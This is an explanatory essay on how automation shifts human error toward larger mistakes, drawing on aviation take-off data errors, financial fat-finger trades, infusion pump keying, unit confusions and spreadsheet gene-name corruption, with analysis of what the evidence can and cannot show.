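# Errors that grow with automation: misplaced decimal points and other mistakes that machines leave to people

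## What it means to say that automation shifts error

Automation transfers a task from a person to a machine. Small mistakes in arithmetic, copying or steady control then become rare, because the machine repeats a fixed procedure and does not tire. But since about 1980, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have argued that automation shifts error to the work people still do rather than eliminating it. People still enter the numbers, choose the settings and decide whether to believe the result, and a mistake in any of these can be much bigger than a slip in long division. The idea developed in aviation and industrial process control. It now also comes up in discussions of generative models, AI systems that produce text, code or images by continuing patterns learned from data.

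### A correct calculation from a wrong number

On the night of 20 March 2009, the crew of Emirates flight EK407, an Airbus A340 with 275 people on board, prepared to leave Melbourne for Dubai. They used a laptop program to calculate the take-off speeds and engine thrust from the aircraft's weight, the weather and the state of the runway. The flight management system showed a weight of 361.9 tonnes, and the crew meant to add one tonne for late changes. The first officer typed 262.9 instead of 362.9, so the program produced speeds and thrust for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter than the real one.

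In *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the government's accident investigator, lists the cockpit checks that failed to catch that figure. The captain looked over the laptop's figures while other people were busy around him. The two pilots skipped a required step, which was to compare aloud the weight in the laptop with the weight in the flight management system. The captain entered the speeds into the aircraft and compared them with the flight plan, but the first officer had copied the flight plan's values from the same laptop, so they matched. Later the first officer read 361.9 from the aircraft's system and 326.9 from the flight plan, corrected himself to 362.9, and amended the flight plan, thinking he had made a copying error. The last check compared two values for a speed that depends mainly on weight. The aircraft's system showed 265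 knots and the laptop had given 225, and the captain accepted the difference although the procedure allowed only 2 knots. The ATSB suggests that he may have missed it because both numbers ended in 5.

The nose did not rise as expected at the calculated speed. The tail struck the runway, the captain called for full thrust, and the aircraft left the ground beyond the runway's end, hitting a light and several antennae. It returned to Melbourne, and the ATSB's *Preliminary report* (2009) recorded no injuries.

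Errors like the one on EK407 had happened before. The ATSB and a French research group each reviewed earlier cases of wrong take-off figures and found at least one serious event a year over two decades. The worst, at Halifax in Canada in 2004, killed all seven crew of a Boeing 747 freighter. Both reviews covered only events that somebody had reported or investigated, so the true number may be higher. We can't tell from these counts whether laptops made such events more common than paper charts did, because that would require comparing their frequency before and after the change.

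### The terms

A human error is an action or omission that departs from what the person intended or what the task required. The term implies no blame, and the person need not be the one operating the machine.

A routine error is a small slip in carrying out a procedure, such as a wrong carry, an illegible digit or a misspelling. Typing a 2 for a 3 looks like one of these, but the size of its effect depends on which digit is wrong. In a weight of 362.9 tonnes, an error of one in the last digit changes the weight by 100 kilograms, while the same error in the first digit changes it by 100 tonnes.

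An order-of-magnitude error makes a result wrong by a factor of ten or more. EK407's weight was only about 28% too low, but an error at Sydney in 2015 came closer. The captain of an AirAsia X flight copied the aircraft's position from a sign at the gate and entered a longitude of 15° 19.8' east instead of 151° 9.8' east, according to the ATSB's *Data entry and navigational issues involving Airbus A330-343X*. This shifted the digits one place, so the navigation system started from a position more than 11,000 kilometres away.

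A surviving error is one that somebody made and no check caught. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, pictured an aircraft's defences as a series of filters, each of which may stop an error or let it through. An error can also survive in part. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, to Citigroup's London trading arm describes such a case. In May 2022 a trader there meant to sell shares worth US$58 million but typed the amount into the field for the number of index units. The software multiplied units by price and built a basket worth US$444 billion, more than 7,000 times what the trader intended. Automatic controls blocked or suspended most of it, and the trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes. By then US$1.4 billion had gone through, which was a third of one percent of the basket but 24 times the intended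 sale. Citigroup lost US$48 million.

In all these cases the machine calculated correctly, and a correct entry would have produced a correct result. A generative model, however, can return a wrong figure even when the request is sound, so both the model and its user can introduce errors.

### Three claims in one

Somebody who holds that automation makes errors bigger may mean any of the following:

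1. The share of large errors rises. Of the mistakes that remain, a greater part are serious ones.
2. The number of large errors rises. More of them happen than before.
3. The total harm rises. All errors together cost more than they used to.

An invented example shows how much these differ. Suppose an office makes 100 errors a year by hand. Ninety-five are small and cost 1 unit each. The other five are tenfold errors, which make a figure ten times too large or too small, and they cost 100 units each. The office then buys a machine, and the table shows two possible outcomes.

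| | By hand | Machine, tenfold errors unchanged | Machine, tenfold errors up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors (cost 1) | 95 | 2 | 2 |
| Tenfold errors (cost 100) | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| All errors | 100 | 7 | 10 |
| Share of tenfold errors | 5% | 71% | 80% |
| Total harm | 595 | 502 | 802 |

If the number of tenfold errors stays at five, total errors fall by 93% but harm falls by only 16%. Only the claim about share is then true. If tenfold errors rise to eight, all three claims are true, and harm goes up by 35% although the office makes a tenth as many mistakes as before. The 93 small errors that vanished had caused 93 units of harm in total, so one extra tenfold error is enough to cancel the gain.

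The claim about share is nearly a matter of arithmetic, because any tool that removes small errors much faster than large ones will raise the share of large ones, even if it is an improvement in every respect. If the tenfold errors had dropped from five to three, their share would still have risen to 60%, while harm would have fallen by about half. So a finding that most remaining mistakes are serious is weak evidence that anything has got worse.

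A rise in the number of large errors does not show that total harm has risen, because that also depends on how much harm each error does. If each tenfold error did 10 units of harm instead of 100, total harm would fall by 43% even as the number of tenfold errors rose from five to eight. If the number stayed at five but people discovered each error later, so that it did 150 units of harm, total harm would rise by 26%.

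It also matters whether one counts errors made or errors that survive. Say the clerks working by hand made 25 tenfold errors a year and caught 20, leaving the five in the table. With the machine they make only ten but catch just two, so eight survive. The clerks now make fewer large errors, but more remain in the finished work. This can happen when the old method forced a check on its users, as the slide rule did by leaving them to place the decimal point themselves. Such a check is incidental, in that people perform it without meaning to, because the manual method requires it.

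Total errors can rise even when the rate per task falls, if easier computation leads people to compute more. Wiener reported the same worry about flying. The airline accident rate had levelled off at around 0.3 per million flights, and with traffic growing, a constant rate meant 25 to 30 lost aircraft a year.

### Where the idea came from

By the late 1970s, microprocessors had made it feasible to automate much of what pilots did by hand. Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA's Ames Research Center thought engineers were drawing the wrong lesson from accident reports. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), they agreed that people make mistakes and are poor monitors, but questioned whether engineers should therefore try to "automate human error out of the system".

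One of their cases concerns autofeather equipment. When an engine on a twin-propeller aircraft loses power just after take-off, a hurried pilot may shut down the wrong one. The equipment is meant to prevent that mistake by detecting the loss and turning the dead engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air. On a flight out of Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose set off the equipment on a healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life. In a milder case, a crew entered into the navigation computer a northern latitude instead of a southern one. Nobody noticed until after take-off, and the aircraft had to turn back because the crew could not reset the system in the air.

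Wiener and Curry thought it highly questionable whether handing functions to machines *always* improves safety, but they did not think that automation made flying more dangerous in general. They credited the ground proximity warning system, an automatic alarm that became mandatory in the United States in 1974, with a dramatic reduction in crashes into terrain, which are among the most serious errors. They supported their thesis with incidents, which can establish that a kind of error exists but not how often it happens. The AirAsia X case gives another reason not to read too much into such incidents, because it shows that an error automation leaves to people can sometimes be fixed by automating the remaining step. The ATSB found that a newer flight management system would have set the position by itself or corrected the captain's entry.

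Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, came to the subject from chemical plants and power stations. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to get rid of him. She found two ironies in this. First, designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble in operation. She added that people who had collected data on these errors were reluctant to publish because the figures were hard to interpret. Second, the operator is left with whatever the designer could not think how to automate, which may amount to "an arbitrary collection of tasks".

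The most important of those tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both harder. Manual skill fades without use, and operators lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The crew of EK407 had a procedure of this type. The captain was to write the laptop's speed on his flight plan and compare it with the aircraft's, but he missed a difference of 40 knots.

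Bainbridge gives a reason to doubt that the five tenfold errors in the invented office would stay at five. The same people now handle the hard cases with less practice and less knowledge of what the process is doing, so they may make more large errors or catch fewer of them. She supported this mechanism with studies of plant operators and of attention, but gave no count of errors before and after automation.

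Bainbridge's paper was influential partly because of its timing. Strauch recalls in a 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had led to calls to remove operators from such systems altogether, and that her paper was among those that explained why this could make matters worse. By late 2016, Strauch had found 1,800 scholarly works that cited it, about three times as many as cited Wiener and Curry. Software developers have since taken it up too. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies it to AI agents that do office work while a person monitors them.

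The claim about the size of errors, rather than the tasks left to people, comes from Wiener. After field studies with Curry at airlines that were introducing highly automated aircraft, he wrote in 1993 that automation "merely changes the nature of error" and that mistakes may have graver consequences. He thought computer-controlled flight may invite large blunders while eliminating the small errors of manual flying, an idea he called the Wiener-Curry hypothesis. A list of aphorisms that pilots pass around under his name includes a blunter version: "Digital devices tune out small errors while creating opportunities for large errors."

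The hypothesis does not fit neatly under any one of the three claims. A change in the nature of error is a change in the shares of different kinds of error, so it belongs with the claim about share. Severity of consequences means the harm per error, and Wiener put forward a change in it only as a possibility. His statement that automation invites large blunders suggests that their number goes up, though he gave no rates. He did not address total harm, and in the same report he noted that air safety had steadily improved before levelling off. He also reported contrary evidence from a 1991 simulator study he had carried out with Curry and others, in which the severity of errors did not differ significantly between crews in a traditional cockpit and crews in a highly automated one.

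## Misplaced decimal points, wrong units and wrong signs

### Who places the decimal point

A slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths on logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The most commonly used scales run only from 1 to 10 and don't show where the decimal point goes, so a reading of 3.46 may also stand for 34.6, 3,460 or 0.00346 (Stoll, *When Slide Rules Ruled*, 2006).

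To multiply 0.854 by 0.344 on a slide rule, the user sets 8.54 against 3.44 and reads the digits 294, which could mean 2.94, 0.294 or 0.0294. To place the decimal point, the user estimates the product as 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and writes 0.294. A calculator shows 0.293776 with the point already in place, and the user can copy it without thinking about its size. If the user keys 8.54 by mistake, the display shows 2.93776, which looks just as convincing, and the procedure doesn't require the user to check whether two numbers below 1 can have a product of nearly 3.

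The rough estimate happened to serve as a check, because people looked at the original figures again to make it. Nobody had introduced it as a safeguard, so when calculators made it unnecessary, people stopped doing it without ever deciding to remove a safeguard.

Walker's *Slide Rule* gives an example in which the user has more information for placing the decimal point. A truck can carry 1,000 kg, and the load is 35 sacks of turnips at 28 kg each. The slide rule gives the digits 98, and since 30 × 30 is 900, the load must be 980 kg. Walker, who used a slide rule throughout engineering school, says that users could usually place the point by instinct, and that a wrong placement usually gave a result so ridiculous that they went back and found the mistake.

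This passage describes two protections, estimating the answer and knowing about the thing being calculated, and the estimate is the weaker one. Stoll's engineers estimate first and then compare the estimate with the number on the rule. That comparison cannot expose a tenfold error in the estimate, because the decimal point comes only from the estimate. Someone who estimates 0.9 times 0.3 as 2.7 will find 294 on the rule, see that the digits roughly agree, and write 2.94. Knowledge of the thing being calculated can expose such an error, because 35 sacks of turnips do not weigh 98 kg. Calculator users can catch errors this way too if they stop to apply what they know.

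### How often slide-rule users got it wrong

Slide-rule users misplaced decimal points, and makers and inventors spent decades on remedies. Chamberlain (1998) surveyed these remedies in *Slide Rule Decimal Point Location Methods* and called the decimal point a "vexing problem" for some users, especially students and occasional users. He quotes a 1910 textbook in which Pickworth wrote that most practised users had no trouble estimating the size of a result, while others found rules for placing the decimal point a considerable help.

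Those rules work by counting digits. For 462 × 0.00623, the slide rule gives the digits 288. The first number has three digits before the point and counts as 3. The second has two zeros after the point and counts as −2. The sum is 1, so the answer has one digit before the point and is 2.88. The sum gives the right count when the slide sticks out to the left, as it does here. When the slide sticks out to the right, the user must subtract 1 from the sum, so 462 × 0.0021, with the digits 97, has a count of 0 and comes to 0.97.

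A user who follows this recipe gets the right answer without any idea of how big it should be, and a user who forgets to subtract the 1 is wrong by a factor of ten. Chamberlain also found that early instruction books gave different cues for the adjustment. One book's cue was the direction in which the slide projected, and another's was the side of the first number on which the result lay. These directions are the same for multiplication but opposite for division.

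Some makers engraved reminders such as "Prod. −1" on the slide rule, or sold cursors with a small dial for keeping count. The first patent Chamberlain lists for such a cursor dates from 1897. A Victorian designer, Charles Hoare, avoided the problem with scales running from 0.1 to 100,000, which showed the decimal point directly. In one version, however, each factor of ten had only an inch of scale, enough for one or two significant digits. Few of these aids sold well, perhaps because users managed without them or because the aids were clumsy. Chamberlain's impression is that most engineers who used the rule regularly relied on a glance or a rough estimate.

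Calculating on paper does not require an estimate either. The usual method for 0.854 × 0.344 is to multiply 854 by 344, which gives 293,776, and then count off six decimal places. Someone who counts off only five writes 2.93776, the same wrong answer that the miskeyed calculator gives.

So the calculator removed one source of tenfold errors, placing the point in the result, but it also removed a chance to notice tenfold errors in the inputs. Reasoning alone can't establish which effect was larger, but people who worked through the change tend to think the loss outweighed the gain. Phillip Pierce, a bridge engineer, writes in *The Case for Three Significant Figures*, in Structure magazine, that affordable calculators made people more likely to copy results from the display without much thought. He says older colleagues could estimate an answer, with the point in the right place, as fast as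 the machine. Stoll reports that engineers from the 1950s miss the days when calculating went together with understanding.

Neither of them counts errors made with either tool, so their claim that large errors became more common rests on testimony and on the mechanism. Stoll mentions that most of the public never took up slide rules because they were hard to learn, whereas anyone can use a calculator. This weakens the testimony, because an engineer who remembers fewer blunders with slide rules may be comparing trained colleagues with everybody. Stoll also concedes that the shortcuts slide-rule users took to simplify problems could hide mistakes and lead to gross errors, and that engineers made walls thicker and bridges stronger than necessary to allow for imperfect calculations.

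### How keys produce tenfold errors

On a keypad, the user types the decimal point like any other character, so one keystroke can change a number by a factor of ten. Thimbleby and Cairns (2010), in *Reducing number entry errors*, call an order-of-magnitude error in either direction "out by 10". If the intended number is 20, that means any result of 2 or less, or 200 or more. They compare the intended number with the one the device acts on, because some devices change what the user types. The definition does not take harm into account. A chemotherapy dose that is out by 2 is probably far more serious than a vitamin C pill count that is out by 10, and harder to notice.

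Number-entry errors most often come from a missing or extra decimal point, a missing or extra zero, or a stray key that ends the entry too early. Thimbleby and Cairns describe a death after an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, ran at 68 millilitres an hour instead of the prescribed 6.8. Investigators found that the decimal-point key needed more force than the digit keys, so a nurse could easily believe she had pressed it when the pump had not registered it.

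Displays can also cause errors. Many devices show "0." before the user has typed anything, and pressing the zero key or the point key doesn't change what is shown. If the user then presses 5, the result may be 5 or 0.5, depending on whether the point key was already pressed. Eight-digit calculators seem to accept longer numbers but don't warn that some digits are lost. In 2009 the United States had 306,900,000 of the world's 6,707,000,000 people, a share of 0.0458. A calculator that ignores everything after the eighth digit divides 30,690,000 by 67,070,000 and shows 0.458, which is ten times too large even though the user typed both numbers correctly.

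Thimbleby and Cairns also tried typing a number that makes no sense, 1.2.3, into a range of products. They got almost as many answers as there were products, and these are some of them:

| Product | Value taken from 1.2.3 | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney-function calculator | 123 | Ignores all decimal points |
| Graseby 3400 infusion pump | 1.3 | Clears the decimals at the second point |
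| Graseby 500 infusion pump | 1.2 | Drops everything after one decimal |
| Casio pocket calculator | 1.23 | Ignores the second point |
| Microsoft Excel | Text, which may count as 0 | Treats the entry as a word |
| OpenOffice spreadsheet | A date | Treats the entry as day, month and year |

A person reading 1.2.3 on a handwritten chart would probably question it. Most of these products instead replace it with a valid number, so the entry no longer looks like a mistake. In Excel, a column total leaves out a cell containing "3.1." (with a stray full stop) without warning, and the feature for tracing a total back to its inputs still shows the cell as included.

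This also makes it hard to say how often people mistype numbers. Medical devices that keep a log usually record the number the software registered, not the keys the user pressed. Thimbleby and Cairns point out that the nurse in the fatal case may even have keyed 6.8 correctly, and that such a log could not prove that she had.

### Whether better design would halve the errors

Their remedy is a keypad that checks the entry after every keystroke. If the characters so far cannot become a valid number, the device beeps, turns the screen red and waits for a correction. Valid numbers follow a medication-safety institute's rules for written doses. A dose below 1 must start with a zero, because readers can mistake ".5 mg" for 5 mg. A whole number must not end in ".0", because they can mistake "1.0 mg" for 10 mg.

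Thimbleby and Cairns conclude that the new keypad would roughly halve the probability of out-by-10 errors. They simulated keying errors rather than testing users, because such errors are too rare to measure in an ordinary experiment. Their most thorough simulation covered every number from 0.01 to 99.99 and assumed that hospitals need each equally often. It replaced intended keys with wrong ones, worked out which number a typical device would have acted on, and recorded whether the new keypad would have blocked the entry.

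The result depends on two quantities for which they had no direct data. The first, *e*, is the chance that a user presses a wrong key, which they estimated at 0.01 to 0.05 based on other kinds of work. The second, *k*, is the ratio of slips that end the entry early to slips that only enter a wrong digit or point. They considered values of *k* from 0.5 to 10 realistic, because on many devices almost any key that isn't a digit or a point ends the entry.

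With *e* at 0.01, the keypad blocks 33% of out-by-10 errors if *k* is 0.5, 45% if *k* is 2 and 53% if *k* is 10. Raising *e* to 0.1 changes these shares by only two or three percentage points. "Halved" is therefore right for the upper part of the range of *k* they thought realistic, but at the bottom the keypad cuts these errors by only a third.

A test of form also can't detect a wrong number that is written correctly. It blocks 6..8 but not 68, so the keypad would have accepted the entry that preceded the death. The simulation covers wrong keys but not keys that fail to register, the fault investigators found in that pump. Real users react to a beep, too, and Thimbleby and Cairns acknowledge that people might become careless because they feel protected, make more slips because the device embarrasses them, or type extra digits to get past the block. The researchers had no data from actual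 use to show whether any of this happens.

### Dose limits in infusion pumps

A machine can catch a well-formed but absurd number only if it has sensible limits to check it against. Newer infusion pumps have a drug library that lists a maximum dose for each drug, and they warn the user when an entry exceeds it. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022) tested such limits before a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki used them.

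Drug doses for newborn babies are easy to get wrong because staff calculate them from body weight, often dilute the drug several times, and work with very small numbers. Newborns have received ten, a hundred and even a thousand times the intended dose. Errors this large are less common in adults.

The researchers began with errors that staff had reported. Of 601 medication reports from 2018 and 2019, 21 concerned a wrong infusion rate, and 11 of those gave enough detail to identify the mechanism. Six of the 11 were decimal errors, three made when ordering the drug and three when programming the pump. Five of the six produced a rate ten times too high and one a rate ten times too low. In two of the other five reports, staff mixed up the rates of two drugs. In the remaining three, they once confused a dose in milligrams with a rate in millilitres an hour, once paused the wrong infusion and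 once misunderstood a change of dose.

These figures show that decimal errors happen on an electronic pump and in an electronic ordering system, but they don't show how often, because reporting was voluntary. A nurse is probably more likely to notice and report a rate that is ten times too high than one that is 20% too high, which would inflate the share of decimal errors. None of the 21 reports recorded more than moderate harm. Thimbleby and Cairns cite a hospital study by Lesar, which suggested that tenfold dosing errors occur in 1% of admissions and that 45% of these errors have serious or severe outcomes. Lesar's study did not cover errors made at the pump.

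Kuitunen and colleagues set each limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose, to leave room for rounding. The limits were soft, so the pump warned users but let them override the warning. A hard limit blocks the entry, but in intensive care a doctor may have good reason to exceed the usual maximum. Two researchers then programmed the pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, with correct rates and with deliberate errors.

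| Rate entered | Entries that set off a warning |
|---|---|
| Usual dose | 0 of 32 |
| Twice the usual dose | 12 of 32 |
| Five times | 26 of 32 |
| Ten times | 32 of 32 |
| The rate of a different drug | 24 of 98 |

This pattern arises because the pump has no record of the dose the doctor intended and compares the entry only with the most that any baby of that weight should get. A doubled dose sets off the warning only if the intended dose was already more than 55% of the usual maximum. The threshold is 22% for a fivefold error and 11% for a tenfold error. Mixing up two drugs usually produces a rate that would be normal for either, so three quarters of those entries set off no warning.

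The tenfold errors in the test all set off a warning because they started from doses above that 11%. Real prescriptions can be lower. In one report from the unit, a doctor had prescribed norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, at 0.03 millilitres an hour, and somebody had programmed the pump at 0.3. At the concentration used in the tests, the limit for a 1 kg baby is 0.82 millilitres an hour, and 0.3 is a normal rate. If the real syringe held the same concentration, the pump would have accepted the tenfold overdose without a warning.

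Even so, dose limits stop the largest errors and let small ones through, which is the opposite of the pattern that Wiener feared. The study by Kuitunen and colleagues doesn't show how many errors the limits stop in practice, because it tested whether the pump warns, not whether anyone responds. Earlier studies that it cites found that staff often override soft limits, partly because badly chosen limits produce so many needless warnings.

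The limit also depends on the baby's weight, which a nurse has to type in unless the pump can get it from the hospital's records. A weight ten times too high raises the limit tenfold. Some hospitals connect the two systems so that the prescribed rate goes straight to the pump for a nurse to confirm. This would remove the keying step, where three of the six decimal errors arose, but the other three arose in the order and would still reach the pump.

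### Right number, wrong unit

Confusing two units can change a quantity by much more than a factor of ten. In March 2015, two sports science students at Northumbria University in England volunteered for an experiment on caffeine and exercise. According to *Northumbria University 'life-threatening' caffeine test fine*, a report from the court, staff gave them each about 30 grams of caffeine, as much as in 300 cups of coffee, instead of 0.3 grams. People have died after taking 18 grams. Both students needed dialysis in intensive care and recovered physically, and the court fined the university £400,000.

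The prosecution said that somebody had done the calculation on a mobile phone and put the decimal point in the wrong place. Deans Court Chambers' *Peter Smith Defends Northumbria University in Health & Safety Case*, an account from the defence barrister's firm, gives the arithmetic. The instructions called for 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 306.4 milligrams for a student weighing 76.6 kg. Instead, somebody multiplied 76.6 by 0.4, got 30.64, and weighed out that many grams.

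The account gives no source for the 0.4. Someone may have tried to convert 4 milligrams into grams, which should have given 0.004. The phone multiplied correctly, so repeating the calculation from 0.4 would not have caught the error. The Independent's *Students took equivalent of 300 cups of coffee in botched experiment* puts the two doses at 30.7 and 32 grams, which suggests that staff used the same wrong factor for both students.

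The university had run this experiment every year since 2009 without trouble until it switched from tablets to powder. The magazine SHP reports that the instructions specified 200-milligram tablets, but none were available. The correct dose is about one and a half tablets. The dose of 30.64 grams would have been 153 tablets, and almost anyone counting out that many for one person would have wondered whether it was right. The switch to powder removed this incidental check, though it involved no new machine. Weighing out 30 grams is as easy as weighing out 0.3, and 30 grams may not look like a great deal to somebody who has never handled the powder. The written guide gave no maximum dose that students could have checked against instead.

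Choosing the wrong unit on a screen can do the same on a far larger scale. On 6 February 2026, an employee of Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, was paying out small rewards for a promotion and entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won. Financial News (2026) reports that customers due 2,000 won, a little over a dollar, received 2,000 bitcoins, then worth about 197 billion won. The error multiplied each payment by the price of a bitcoin in won, nearly 100 million. In total, Bithumb credited customers with about 620,000 bitcoins but held only about 40,000 to 50,000.

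The missing check could have been automatic, since the exchange's own systems held the figures showing that it was giving away more than twelve times what it owned. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident* reports that the Bank of Korea named the entry mistake as the primary cause, but called the absence of internal controls against such mistakes the core reason.

Bithumb reversed most of the mistaken credits. The Korea Times (2026) puts its compensation to users at about 2.5 billion won (1.6 million dollars), or about 0.004% of the more than 60 trillion won credited by mistake. As with Citigroup's mistaken share sale in 2022, the size of the entry is a poor guide to how much was lost.

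### Zeros that nobody typed

Citigroup made another such error in April 2024, this time without losing money. It credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 (Gandel and Franklin, 2025, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*).

The trouble began when an automated screen for possible sanctions breaches, working as intended, stopped four payments totalling 280 dollars on their way to an account in Brazil. Staff soon cleared them, but the payments remained stuck in the system. The bank's technology team then told an employee to enter them by hand through a rarely used back-up program. Its amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the user had to delete before typing, and the employee did not delete them.

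In the earlier cases, somebody typed a wrong character or left one out. Here the software supplied the wrong characters, and the employee failed to delete them. The task fits Bainbridge's description of what automation leaves to people, because it arose only when the normal process failed and hardly anyone had practice in it.

A second official assigned to check the entry approved it. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the payment went through, and the bank reversed it hours later. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that Citigroup said it could not have executed a payment of that size, and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. That is plausible, since the bank was worth about 150 billion dollars. But it means that later controls, rather than the two people who saw the number, protected the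 bank.

Gandel and Franklin also saw an internal report that listed ten near misses of a billion dollars or more at Citigroup in 2024, down from 13 the year before. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no public figures for comparing Citigroup with its competitors, or today's banks with those that kept their books by hand.

### Wrong signs

An entry with the wrong sign can have every digit correct. In the incident that Wiener and Curry describe, the crew entered their starting position as a northern latitude when it was a southern one. The letter N or S acts as a plus or minus sign, so the error is twice the latitude. For an aircraft at 34 degrees south, roughly the latitude of Sydney, the entered position would be 68 degrees, or about 7,500 km, from the true one. At 1 degree south, the error would be about 220 km.

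The safeguards against tenfold errors are of little use here. The entered number is the same size as the intended one, so this is not an out-by-10 error. The entry passes a format check because 34 degrees north is a properly written latitude, and it passes a range check because aircraft do take off from there. Wiener and Curry note that an inertial navigation system, which works out its position from its own measured movements, becomes less tolerant of a wrong starting position as it aligns itself before flight, but this did not expose the error here. Comparing the entry with the departure airport's stored position would expose the error at once, but a crew member who glances over the entry sees the expected digits and has to notice that one letter is wrong.

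## Wrong selections, silent substitutions, wrong modes and copied mistakes

The crew that entered a northern latitude instead of a southern one had only two letters to choose from. Most software offers much longer lists, of drugs, patients, accounts or files, and a user can pick the wrong line without typing a wrong digit or misplacing a decimal point.

### The drug next to the one intended

A doctor who prescribes on paper has to recall a drug's name and write it out, sometimes illegibly. With an electronic system, the doctor types a few letters and clicks a name. The name is always legible and correctly spelled, but the doctor may make a selection error, which means clicking the name of the wrong drug.

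Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020), in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, interviewed ten doctors, six nurses and seven pharmacists who prescribed electronically at a large hospital in the English West Midlands. Eighteen of the 23 named choosing the wrong item from a drop-down list as a cause of errors. These included "juxtaposition errors", in which the prescriber clicks the drug just before or after the intended one and orders a medicine for a different condition. The software also suggested a drug name after the prescriber typed the first few letters, and it was easy to accept the suggestion by mistake. Some prescribers thought touch screens made this worse.

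The prescribers felt that this would not happen on paper. One junior doctor said, "when you are doing written prescribing, you know what you're writing". Carbamazepine treats epilepsy, and carbimazole treats an overactive thyroid. To write one instead of the other by hand, a doctor has to think of the wrong drug. A slip of the pen usually produces a misspelling that isn't a drug name, so a pharmacist can often work out what the doctor meant, or ask. But the two names are close together in an alphabetical list, where a slip of one line selects another real drug.

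A pharmacist can also misread a handwritten "carbimazole" as "carbamazepine". But handwriting mainly causes confusion between names that look alike, while a list can also lead someone to pick the wrong name just because it is next to the right one. The size of the slip is also unrelated to the size of its effect. Alshahrani and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a wrong choice from a drop-down menu produced an order for diamorphine, a strong opioid, at 70 times the required dose.

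The figure of 18 out of 23 is the number of people who mentioned the problem, not the number of errors. The participants had volunteered in response to an email, and the interviewer opened the discussion with three cases of prescribing errors, which may have brought some kinds of error to mind more readily than others. The interviews are good evidence that prescribers in all three professions recognise the mistake, but they don't show how often it happens or whether it outweighs the errors that legible prescriptions prevent.

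A survey of pharmacists, who receive these prescriptions, has a similar limit. In 2008, Galt, Fuji and colleagues (2019), in *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, asked pharmacists in Nebraska which errors each of 13 technologies had reduced and which they had seen occur with its use. The 535 participants gave 1,908 descriptions of errors reduced and 1,344 of errors that came with the technology, such as a bar code scanner that matched a product to the wrong drug. Since the form asked for both kinds, and a description may stand for one event or a hundred, these totals are weak evidence of whether the technologies reduced more errors than they introduced. Galt and colleagues note that electronic prescriptions save pharmacists time on handwriting, but that pharmacists spend some of this time sorting out wrong choices from drop-down menus. They can only sort out the ones they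 notice, and a neatly printed order for the wrong drug doesn't force a phone call the way an illegible prescription does.

### Gene names that turn into dates

Software can also replace a correct entry with a wrong one. Spreadsheets automatically assign a data type to each cell, and a few gene names look like dates. When a biologist pastes in a list of genes, Microsoft Excel by default changes SEPT2 (short for septin 2) to 2-Sep and MARCH1 to 1-Mar.

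The spreadsheet stores each date as a count of days since the start of 1900. If somebody later changes the column's format to plain numbers, a SEPT2 that had become 2 September 2006 turns into 38962. This looks like an ordinary catalogue number, and saving the file makes the change permanent.

Excel also corrupts some laboratory identifiers by reading them as numbers in scientific notation. It converts 2310009E13 to 2,310,009 followed by 13 zeros, or about 2.31E+19. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, mistakenly print the result as 2.31E+13, which is too small by a factor of a million.

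A person copying a list of gene names by hand would sometimes get letters wrong, but would be unlikely to write a date in place of a gene name. Pasting avoids the copying errors and makes lists of tens of thousands of genes practical, but few people will read lists that long line by line.

Ziemann and colleagues wrote a program to search the Excel files that accompany papers in 18 journals, then opened every suspect file to confirm the result. They found 23,861 converted gene names in 704 papers. In 166 of the 987 affected files, nothing else in the file identified the genes, so a reader could not recover the original names. Some errors were in the first few lines, which suggests that nobody checked those files properly before publication.

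The finding attracted a lot of attention, and Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) expected the errors to become less common. In *Gene name errors*, they searched a wider range of journals and found no decline. *Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing such files, gives a smaller count.

| Count | Material | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ziemann and colleagues | Papers with gene lists in 18 journals, 2005–2015 | 704 of 3,597 (19.6%) |
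| Abeysooriya and colleagues | Open-access genomics papers with gene lists, 2014–2020 | 3,436 of 11,117 (30.9%) |
| *Gene Updater* | Files with gene names from several journals, June 2022 | 28 of 81 (34.6%) |

The three counts cover different material, so the rising percentages aren't evidence that the problem grew. The 2021 search also looked for five-digit numbers like 38962, which the 2016 search had missed. These made up about 16% of the affected files in a subset that Abeysooriya and colleagues examined. Leaving them out would lower the 2021 figure from 30.9% to roughly 26%, and the wider choice of journals probably explains much of the remaining gap. The 2021 count used one method throughout, and its yearly share stayed between 28% and 33%.

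It may have stayed so steady partly because Excel, under its usual settings, changes a vulnerable name every time someone enters it, so practice doesn't make the error rarer unless people know about it. Longer lists are also more likely to contain a vulnerable name. Abeysooriya and colleagues suggest that this is why prestigious journals did worse, with errors in 53% of the papers with gene lists in *Cell* and 44% of those in *Nature*, although they did not test the explanation.

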